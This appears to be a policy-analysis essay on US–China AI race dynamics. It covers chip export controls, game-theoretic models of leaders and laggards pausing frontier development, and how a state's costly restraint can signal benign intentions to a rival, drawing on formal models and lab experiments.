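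On these numbers, the claim about a joint pause is only half right, because the distant laggard has more reason than the leader to want the race ended but less reason to want it paused. If both countries pause and later resume with the same gap, the laggard gains 15.6 points and the leader gains 29.4, because a state that expects to win has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the race ends for good and both share the benefits, the laggard gains 59.3 points and the leader loses 14.3.

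The two-point cut in risk from a laggard's pause may also be an overestimate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the danger depends on how far the most capable developer is ahead of safety research, so a follower's pause doesn't reduce it. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing to catch up. They model companies, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China.

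Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that only the winner's precautions matter, so a laggard that is almost certain to lose barely makes the world safer by taking more. Suppose that the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and a winner that raced has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe. Under their formulas, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the leader pauses against a racing rival once a catastrophe is about 0.3 times as bad as winning is good, while the laggard pauses only once a catastrophe is about four times as bad as winning is good.

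For a state far behind, then, pausing alone costs little and achieves little, unless it persuades the leader to slow down as well.

### A slowdown that is already happening

China gives up less by pausing when it is under chip export controls, because part of the slowdown would happen anyway. In the earlier example of controls that halve China's pace, the gap reaches ten months after half a year even if neither state pauses. A Chinese pause would take it to thirteen, so pausing adds three months instead of the six it would add without controls. The controls also make a voluntary pause easier to mistake for a forced one.

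The shortage worsened in November, when the new American rule limited Chinese firms' access to foreign data centres. These supplied roughly 30% of the firms' AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Tian and Ng, 2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected this overseas capacity to nearly triple within a year, from the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.8 million. The rule therefore threatens much of China's planned growth in computing power as well as its existing supply. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

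Chinese factories can't fill the gap quickly. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. SMIC, the country's top chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), but the article's sources doubt that those suppliers can produce enough and expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

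The effects on new models are uncertain but could be large. Anonymous insiders cited by Cornelißen say the delays threatening Z.ai and Moonshot could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Kimi K4 to the middle of that year if Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power. If they are right, some labs would give up almost nothing under a Chinese promise to release no new frontier model for the next few months. Alibaba would give up more, since it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in the week the rule came out, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

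The shortage affects training much more than everyday use. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that Tencent's executives said their cloud business mainly runs existing models and needs surprisingly few domestic chips to do so, while the next version of their Hunyuan model would take longer to train. Other companies have less spare capacity. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced capacity, driven by heavy use of language models and AI agents, while weaker chips sit idle, partly because of incompatible software. A pause in training would help companies in that position by freeing advanced chips to serve customers.

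China may lose more by pausing later than it would now. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects production of the company's own chips to ramp up in 2027 or 2028, and says they can already train very large models. Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's, but expects China to compensate by linking more of them together and making its models more efficient. As the chip shortage eases, China will lose closer to a full month of progress for each month it pauses. A pause that covered training but left chip factories running would reduce the loss, just as continued data centre construction would for the United States.

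### What China is racing for

The calculation so far gives winning the same value for both states, but China's government may care more about adopting AI widely than about reaching human-level AI first. Kyle Chan describes the country as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that could do any mental task a human can. Graylin says the national "AI Plus" plan aims to bring AI into 70% of industry and later 90%, and that only one or two Chinese labs share the American outlook on AGI.

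If that is true, a frontier pause takes away something China values less, and China can continue adoption with the models it already has. Suppose winning the race is worth 30 to China instead of 100, with everything else as before. A laggard two months behind then loses about 5 points by pausing alone, instead of about 21. A laggard seven months behind gains about a point, if its pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%.

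Graylin's best evidence is China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington offered them. The H200 is about twice as powerful as Huawei's chips, so a country in a hurry to reach AGI should have bought it. Graylin infers that Beijing cares more about an independent chip industry than about reaching a benchmark a few months sooner. But a government preparing for a long race to AGI would also want to protect its chipmakers, and refusing the H200s hurt Chinese labs less while they could rent better chips abroad. In early November, before the new American rule, Beijing was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. If it keeps them out now that there is less overseas capacity to rent, Graylin's interpretation will look stronger.

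Cai calls the contrast between an American focus on the frontier and a Chinese focus on applications "excessively binary". Cai says the two approaches are converging, as China strengthens its frontier models and basic research while the United States catches up on industrial use. Company behaviour supports this. Wu announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and Chinese labs went to great lengths to rent foreign chips for training. The focus on applications seems to describe the Chinese government better than its leading labs. A pause would therefore fall mainly on companies whose ambitions go further than the official plan, so it would be easier for Beijing to order than for the labs to accept.

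Even a government interested only in adopting AI would lose something by pausing. Cai says that AI applications in industry, healthcare and finance still have to become stable and reliable, and better models might help. Security is a larger worry. Kyle Chan warns that the United States would be in trouble if China were first to have a model that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos and tried it on American defences. Chinese officials have the same reason to fear American models. A country that puts AI into most of its factories and public services has more systems to defend, and falling from seven months behind to thirteen would give its rival six more months to find flaws in those systems first.

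## What formal models of races say about leaders and followers

A state deciding whether to slow down has to guess how its rival will respond, and the response may depend on who is ahead. In a formal model of a race, both sides choose, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side would want to change its own if the other's stayed the same.

### How a lead pays for safety

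Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

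When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety is

gap ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. The gap is the difference in capability between the top two teams.

Suppose there are two teams, the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, and imagine that the leader chooses first. If it chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by going just below 0.3, which is worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so the follower cuts its safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.25 instead, the follower would have to go down to 0.05 to win, which is worth no more to it than the 0.05 it gets by letting the leader win. A safety level of 0.25 is therefore the highest the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, and it leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

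| Gap in capability | Leader's safety if e = 0.8 | Leader's safety if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Until the leader reaches maximum safety, doubling its lead increases its safety as much as halving the enmity between the teams would. At parity, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain. This result is so extreme because, in the model, the slightest advantage in score wins outright and the teams can't agree to stop. The model also assumes the leader has good intentions, since a leader can use its lead only for safety, whereas a real government might prefer to extend the lead.

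### When the laggard gambles

The follower never wins in that model when capabilities are known, but it can in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two states are learning about a dangerous technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state either waits in the hope of learning more or deploys a version that its knowledge allows. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is riskier than deploying a weaker one that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is safe. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, which is always worse than losing.

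A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when it would cut corners. Suppose it expects to lose unless it acts now. If it deploys immediately, it has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing later anyway. If the harm to it is 1 from a disaster and e from losing, its expected harm is 0.11 + 0.5e if it deploys and e if it waits, so it deploys if e is above 0.22. If weaker technology cut its chance of winning to 4%, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if e was above about 0.73.

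Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard deploys it at once. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can achieve the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak, it waits, and catching up increases the danger. A China that is several months behind but has strong models looks more like the capable laggard than the weak one. Whether it would risk deploying at once then depends mainly on how bad its government thinks an American victory would be.

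A capable laggard can also make the leader less patient, so that in some cases the leader deploys early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Both effects depend on the assumption that a state can win outright with inferior technology, however far ahead its rival is. A laggard that had to catch up first would have less reason to gamble.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that people who are behind take more risks, though the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. In the experiment, 338 participants played a race in pairs. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The two hypotheses registered in advance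 failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' attitudes to risk.

The finding about position comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant, and only with a control for the player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate changed sign. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor, with the odds of an unsafe reply about 80% higher if that move was unsafe. This modestly supports the idea that a rival might answer restraint with restraint, but the players were not governments, and their unsafe choices put only themselves at risk.

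### Buying the laggard's restraint

A leader might compensate the laggard for not racing. The title of *The IAEA Solution* by Stafford and Trager (2022) refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. In the paper's model, two states decide each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits. At some unknown point, a discovery produces transformative AI, which ends the race, brings the winner a large reward and harms the loser.

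Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which usually means racing.

A wider gap makes the laggard more willing to accept a bargain, because it would probably lose a race, but makes the leader less willing to offer one, because it would probably win. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader does. They call this the Goldilocks effect. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, no gap works, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough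 behind drops out without being offered anything.

A leader that can't persuade a laggard to stop its research by offering money can sometimes do so by sharing technology. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and refuses. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. The deal can sometimes work even if the leader can't observe the laggard's research, because secret research is expensive and an accident would expose it.

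The bargain has two problems when applied to the United States and China. Only the laggard has to hold back, so China would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first. Chinese labs also already learn a good deal from American models through distillation, without promising anything in return. The United States would have to stop most of that copying before it could trade technology for restraint.

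### Why a leader that can slow down may not want to

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued that the United States should race less if China has caught up. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead might reasonably run, but two runners who start level would do better to call the race off. Similarly, two states at parity each face a serious chance of being dominated, and if they dislike that risk enough, they should prefer a truce that gives both advanced AI at about the same time.

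Some formal models also include momentum, meaning that each further step of lead is worth more than the one before. In these models, a state that is far ahead has the most reason to keep extending its lead, while two states at parity gain little from their first efforts to get ahead. The claim about parity is less convincing, because if leads grow by themselves, a small early advantage could be worth a great deal, and each state would have reason to fear that the other was about to gain one.

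This seems to conflict with the view that a large lead makes restraint easier, but the two views are compatible if we distinguish between forms of restraint. A state far ahead can slow down for months without losing the race, but it may be unwilling to because it expects to win. A small calculation illustrates the difference. As before, winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if both states race and 5% if both stop for good and share the benefits equally. The forecasting error is again four months. Suppose also that a three-month pause by the leader alone would cut the risk to 15%.

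| Lead, in months | Leader's chance of finishing first | Leader's gain from ending the race | Leader's gain from pausing alone for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.5 | −15.7 |
| 2 | 69% | 7.2 | −16.2 |
| 4 | 84% | −4.8 | −11.4 |
| 7 | 96% | −14.3 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 99% | −17.0 | 7.1 |

On these numbers, a leader would want to end the race only if it were less than about three months ahead. A leader ten months ahead would refuse to end the race but would gain by pausing alone. A longer lead makes a state more able to restrain itself, but less willing if restraint means giving up the prize. It makes the state more willing if it can pause and still expect to win. For the American lead of five to nine months estimated earlier, a three-month pause yields anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 5. A slightly different estimate of how much safety the pause adds could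 change whether the leader gains or loses by it.

Parity also looks less promising in the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which each state either races or pauses to make its AI safer. A state that pauses stays in the contest with worse odds. A leader with an 80% chance of winning still has a 65% chance if it pauses and the laggard doesn't. Applying their formulas, with the same assumptions as in the previous section, gives these outcomes:

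| How bad a catastrophe is, relative to how good winning is | Two equal states | A leader with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Both race | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 0.8 to 1.8 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 2.2 | Both pause | Both pause |

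Where the table gives two outcomes, each state prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, so a joint pause depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues call the case in which only the leader pauses "Subversion".

A lead makes one state willing to pause even if it fears catastrophe much less, but it makes a joint pause harder to reach because the laggard has more to gain by racing. Equal states can settle on a joint pause once a catastrophe is about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, while unequal states need a ratio of 1.8. This partly supports Goldstein and Salib. Below 0.8, though, equal states always race, because in the model they can't share the prize. Even if both pause, they are still competing for all of it, so they can't make the truce available to the runners on the starting line. The danger of parity therefore depends on whether the United States and China could agree to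 divide the benefits of AI and trust each other to do it.

Even if the two states could agree to pause, parity would make cheating easier. Gan compares two followers that are both six months behind during a joint pause. If the follower's own research is much weaker, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. States near parity would therefore have less time to respond if an agreement failed, even though they have more reason to want one.

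### What a leader gets by slowing down alone

The two strongest recent models with unequal players differ on what happens to the lead. In Gan's main scenario, where the follower gets most of its progress by copying, a leader six months ahead could stop completely for 12 months before the follower drew level. It could keep its lead for good by advancing as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. That would take less than 1% of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50% it devotes to improving its models when it advances at full speed.

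Gan estimates that the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both states race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. The leader's pause therefore accounts for nearly all the reduction in risk. These estimates rest on the assumption that the first state to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. When Gan instead assumed that the follower carries on to its own finish, the probability of catastrophe under a joint 24-month pause rose from 7% to 79%. Pausing alone reduces the risk much less if the leader can't control what its rival does afterwards.

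Slowing down at the wrong time could make things worse. In Gan's scenario, limits on monthly risk make the leader safer but raise the total risk when the follower keeps racing. The limits slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its entire lead to get the follower to slow down too. Once the follower has caught up, the two advance together at the speed of safety research.

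The leader agrees to slow down until the follower catches up only if it expects the follower to slow down afterward. In one example, slowing to the speed of safety research until the follower catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing throughout is worth 0.3448. The difference is only 1.5%, but the leader still chooses to race. If the danger is high enough, the leader gains from briefly slowing to the speed of safety research, even against a rival that always races. But if safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing because the wait would be too long. A leader in this model that delays slowing down may therefore no longer want to do so later.

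Here, restraint by the follower makes waiting less attractive to the leader, because the follower then takes longer to catch up. This result probably applies better to companies than to states. It is hard to imagine an American government pausing so that China could catch up, and Chinese restraint would more likely reassure Washington than annoy it.

### What the models leave out

Many race models can't be used to work out who should slow down first, because their players are identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two equal competitors that learn about safety at the same rate. When the players are unequal, the modeller usually assumes that both know who is ahead and by how much. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from six weeks to eleven months, so officials could believe they were almost anywhere in the tables above.

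A race may be safer when teams don't know how capable they and their rivals are. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67% when everybody knows everything, because teams that discover they are close take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how far apart the states turn out to be.

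Stafford and Trager object that models in which each side chooses only once miss the main use of information. States that interact repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating only if they can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh's results support this objection. If a company can hide its progress for six months and safety research advances at half the speed of racing, a company that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of racing before its rival finds out. Secrecy might therefore calm a race with no agreement while making an agreement harder to sustain.

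The models also treat each country as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American leaders face an election every four years, which could favour choices that a state planning for the long term would reject. Even if the leading state could withstand a pause over ten years, its president might reject one for fear of losing the next election.

The models' most important omission may be uncertainty about the rival's aims. Suppose the leader in the first worked case is 0.2 ahead, has an enmity of 0.8 and doesn't know whether its rival's is 0.8 or 0.4. With a safety level of 0.25 the leader wins against either kind of rival, but with a level of 0.5 it wins only against the milder one, because the more hostile one would undercut it. The leader does better with the higher level if it thinks the chance of facing the more hostile rival is below about 57%.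 A modest change in belief can therefore double the leader's precautions, but none of these models allows a state to learn about its rival's aims by watching what the rival gives up.

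## What restraint tells a rival, depending on who shows it

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), which presents the best-known model of reassurance, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. The leading and lagging states run different risks when they hold back, so the same restraint can mean different things depending on which of them shows it.

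### How much trust restraint requires

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version of Kydd's model with simple numbers. Applied to AI, cooperating means holding back development and defecting means racing.

| What happens | Value to a benign state | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
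| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by racing whatever its rival does. A benign state wants to do the same as its rival, so it has to guess what the rival will do. Let t be its trust, meaning the probability it gives to the rival being benign, and suppose that a benign rival would hold back. Holding back is then worth 2t − (1 − t). Racing is worth t, because it brings 1 against a benign rival and 0 against a hostile one. Holding back is at least as good if

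2t − (1 − t) ≥ t

which is true when t is at least 1/2. In a single round, a benign state should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to be benign as hostile.

This threshold assumes that both states would lose equally if the other took advantage of them. If the loss is c instead of 1, the threshold becomes

c ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose that a leader with a comfortable lead would lose only 0.25 and an exposed laggard would lose 3. The leader then needs trust of just 0.2, and the laggard needs 0.75. A loss of 3 suits a laggard that is close behind or fears what the leader could do with a longer lead. A laggard with almost no chance of winning has less to lose by pausing, so its c could be much smaller.

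Despite the leader's low threshold, the more exposed laggard's distrust can keep both states racing. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is benign, the leader trusts enough to hold back but the laggard doesn't. Even a benign laggard would then race, and a leader that foresaw this would have no reason to hold back either.

The leader can avoid this problem by moving first, if the laggard can see its move. A benign laggard that sees the leader hold back gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by racing, so it reciprocates however little it trusted the leader beforehand. Moving first also requires less trust from the leader, since it can no longer hope to race while the laggard holds back. The threshold falls to c ÷ (2 + c), which is about 0.11 for the leader in the example. The laggard would need trust of 0.6 to move first.

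On these numbers, it is clearly better for the leader to start. But this result assumes that the leader can't reverse its decision after the laggard has followed. A lab can restart a training run quickly, so the laggard also has to judge what the leader will do next, which depends on the leader's aims.

### How large a first step has to be

Kydd proposes that states overcome mistrust by cooperating on something smaller first. The game has two rounds, and the payoffs in the first are multiplied by a factor, α. At α = 0.5, for instance, the first round matters half as much as the second. Each state sees what the other did in the first round before it chooses again.

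Suppose each state starts with trust of 0.3. A hostile state that holds back in the first round loses α compared with racing, whichever type of rival it faces. In return, it has a 30% chance of fooling a benign rival into holding back in the second round, which would gain it 2. Its expected gain from the deception is therefore 0.6, so it will pretend to be benign if α is below 0.6 and race if α is above that.

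A benign state, by contrast, gains α by holding back against a benign rival and loses α against a hostile one, for an expected loss of 0.4α at this level of trust. Its 30% chance of establishing mutual restraint in the second round is again worth 0.6, so it is willing to hold back as long as α is below 1.5.

When α is between 0.6 and 1.5, benign states hold back and hostile states race, so a single round reveals which is which. Kydd concludes that such a range exists however little the two states trust each other. But the range gets much narrower as trust falls. At a trust level of 0.1, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and real governments could hardly measure the stakes that precisely.

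The range also depends on how exposed a state is. The table extends the illustration to unequal states, assuming that each still starts with trust of 0.3 and that the size of a state's first step affects only its own payoffs.

| State | Loss if the rival takes advantage (c) | Smallest step that a hostile state would refuse | Largest step that a benign state would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a cushion | 0.25 | 1.26 | No limit |
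| Equal state | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Exposed laggard | 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The laggard can prove that its aims are benign with a first step only a quarter as important as what comes later, because a hostile laggard would find even that too dangerous. The leader has to put more at stake in its first step than in its second. If both states take first steps of the same relative size, no size is both large enough to prove that the leader's aims are benign and small enough for a benign laggard to risk.

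So a laggard that restrains itself by choice should be easier to believe than a leader that does the same, but a rival often can't tell whether the laggard had a choice.

### Restraint that a state could not avoid

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observer should change its mind. As an illustration, suppose that the observer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that its rival is benign. It also believes that 80% of benign states and 20% of hostile ones would hold back in the rival's position. After seeing the rival hold back, it should believe that the rival is benign with probability

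(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Now suppose the rival is short of chips, and 70% of hostile states would hold back in its position because they couldn't do much else. The same behaviour then raises the probability only to about 0.33. The observer has learned almost nothing, even though the rival may have given up just as much progress as in the first case.

The shortage also makes racing less suspicious. Without it, racing would lower the observer's belief that the state is benign from 0.3 to about 0.10, because most benign states would have held back. With the shortage, that belief falls only to about 0.22. A leader that is free to choose therefore reveals more about itself whether it races or holds back. It can reassure its rival by slowing down, but refusing to do so is also more damaging.

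In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) applies this reasoning to rising states, whose power is growing relative to their rivals'. While a rising state is weak, stronger states can punish it, so it has reason to cooperate even if its aims conflict with theirs. That pressure weakens as the state grows stronger, so its early cooperation may be a poor guide to what it will do later.

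A rising state with hostile aims also has a reason to hide them. If it reveals them too early, its rivals may try to stop its rise while they still can. By cooperating for a few more years, it can gain enough power to pursue those aims at less risk. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when it had not yet seriously challenged the existing international order. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation let its economy grow without provoking containment. The United States responded to the uncertainty by hedging.

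Yoder treats a rising state's restraint as some evidence of its intentions. The most hostile states tend to pursue their aims immediately rather than feign restraint, so restraint makes it less likely that a state is one of them. Formal models also suggest that signals can remain informative enough to avert a preventive war between states with compatible aims. During a large shift in power, though, signals often can't remove all the doubt, and some needless competition remains.

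A state that lags in AI isn't necessarily rising. If China remains seven months behind, it isn't gaining on the United States. If AI speeds up American research more than Chinese research, the United States is the state that will soon face fewer constraints, and Chinese officials could apply Yoder's argument to American restraint. Yoder thinks a declining state's aims are usually easier to judge, because others have already seen how it behaved at the height of its power. That record is less useful in the case of AI if the greatest power AI could give a state is still to come.

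#### Making the choice visible

A lagging state can make its restraint more convincing by giving up something it could still do despite its chip shortage. If China promised to hold back models that the latest American chip rule was going to delay anyway, the promise would reveal little about its aims. Leaving usable advanced chips idle, or continuing the restraint after domestic chip production had recovered, would reveal more.

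Suppose forced restraint has raised the observer's belief that China is benign from 0.3 to 0.33. If chips then become plentiful and China continues to hold back, as 80% of benign states and 20% of hostile ones would, that belief should rise to about 0.66. But the United States might have to decide what to do well before the shortage ends.

The stronger state can also make the weaker one's behaviour easier to interpret. Yoder describes one way to do this, which is to keep limited containment in place however the rival behaves. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, because it will meet some opposition anyway. Alternatively, the stronger state can withdraw from a region, which lets the rival show how it would act with fewer constraints.

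These ideas imply a trade-off in chip export policy. Permanent controls reduce the reward for deception, but they also make Chinese restraint look forced. Looser controls would give China more of a choice, so the United States would learn more if China still held back. But large-scale chip sales might shorten the American lead by many months, and no American government is likely to give up that much of its lead just to find out whether China would restrain itself voluntarily.

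### When the leader gives up too little

A leader with plenty of chips can choose whether to pause, so nobody can easily dismiss its pause as forced. But a hostile government with a very long lead would also lose little by pausing.

If the laggard continues at full speed, a three-month pause lowers the chance of finishing first by 24 percentage points for a leader four months ahead, but by only about three for a leader ten months ahead. These figures use the four-month forecasting error from the earlier sections. A hostile leader might give up three points to look peaceful, especially if the laggard slowed down in response, but it would be much less willing to give up 24.

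But the leader can deal with this problem by pausing for longer. If a leader ten months ahead paused for six months, it would lose about 15 percentage points instead of three, but would still be four months ahead if the laggard carried on. A leader with a short lead may be unable to make such a substantial sacrifice and stay in front. The laggard has no such simple remedy, because if its rival thinks the pause is forced, extending it may add no evidence until the constraint is lifted.

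A long pause also hurts benign states, which Yoder considers a general obstacle to reassurance. Holding back from a source of power makes even a sincere state more vulnerable to its rival and to third parties. By contrast, some signals hurt only a state that is lying. A public promise to defend a territory, for example, hurts a government only if it later backs down. The more reluctant benign states are to make themselves vulnerable, the easier it is for hostile states to pass as benign by offering equally small gestures.

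A president might try to avoid the sacrifice by publicly promising to hold back, hoping that voters would punish anyone who broke the promise. Yoder doubts that this would work well. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival, and in the experiments Yoder reviews, audiences punished broken assurances less than empty threats, or not at all. Some earlier experiments found more support for such promises, but later researchers failed to replicate them. An American promise to slow AI development would therefore be much less convincing than an actual slowdown.

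#### Why the leader paused

Even when a state gives up a lot by pausing, its rival may not learn what it wants to know. Yoder points out that a state's behaviour can have several motives, only some of which matter to the observer. China might want control of the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, influence over shipping or national identity. The United States cares much more about the military and shipping motives than about the other two.

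A state might pause AI development because it has peaceful intentions towards its rival, or because it is afraid of its own systems. A hostile government that feared losing control of its AI would have the same reason to stop as a peaceful one. The brief pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 were evidence that the companies took their models' break-ins seriously, but they gave no evidence of whether the US government would exploit a Chinese slowdown.

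Such a pause could still be useful to the rival. If both states fear the same catastrophe, each can expect the other to hold back for as long as the fear lasts, whatever its wider ambitions. Neither could safely count on the restraint continuing once safety research had solved the problem.

Concealment weakens the evidence further. In the example where 80% of benign states and 20% of hostile ones hold back, suppose half of the hostile states that continue can hide it. Then 60% of all hostile states will appear to have stopped, and the observer's belief that the state is benign rises from 0.3 to only 0.36, almost as small a change as in the example of forced restraint. The leader may have more trouble disproving the suspicion that it is secretly continuing. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, it could leave 90% of its capacity idle and still have as much running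 as China has in total.

### What experiments on restraint have found

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University, collecting 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. Players met in random pairs, and each received either the benign or the hostile payoffs, worth up to $1 in the second round. They knew their own type and the probability that the other player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second. After the first round, each player saw what the other had done and earned 50 cents for correctly guessing the other's type.

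Restraint was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher, as Kydd's model predicts. Benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85% at the highest. About half of all players should have been benign, so cooperation at the lowest stakes was only slightly better than no evidence. An observer who initially put the probability that a player was benign at 0.3 would raise it to roughly 0.39 after seeing cooperation at the lowest stakes, and to roughly 0.71 at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after cooperation at higher stakes.

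Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, which also fits the model. But they cooperated far less often than the model predicts. It implies that they should always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. Averaged across the three levels of trust, the highest rate of cooperation was just over 40%. Even when players had been told that the other was probably benign, the rate never rose above 54%.

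Low initial trust hurt cooperation more than Kydd's theory suggests. When only a third of players were benign, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. The same could happen between two governments that already suspect each other. Even if a gesture of the right size exists in theory, the government that ought to make it may not dare to, or its rival may not respond.

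Some players were more suspicious than the evidence justified. When a benign player should rationally have cooperated in the first round, 43.4% of choices were to defect. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, cooperating earned an average of $0.91 and defecting earned $0.65. Players who defected when they should have cooperated guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes found no sign that players became less suspicious with practice.

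Both players in this experiment were equally vulnerable, so the results don't directly show how people respond to the same gesture from a stronger or a weaker rival. They do support the idea that restraint is more convincing when the player showing it stands to lose more by it, which is the basis for expecting differences between leaders and laggards.

#### Conciliation from an exposed position

Experiments on GRIT, Osgood's strategy of announced concessions, resemble the laggard's problem more closely. In Lindskold's *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), 96 people played 30 rounds against a programmed opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either continued this way or announced a conciliatory policy and carried it out, with some retaliation when the person took advantage. In the last ten, it always cooperated.

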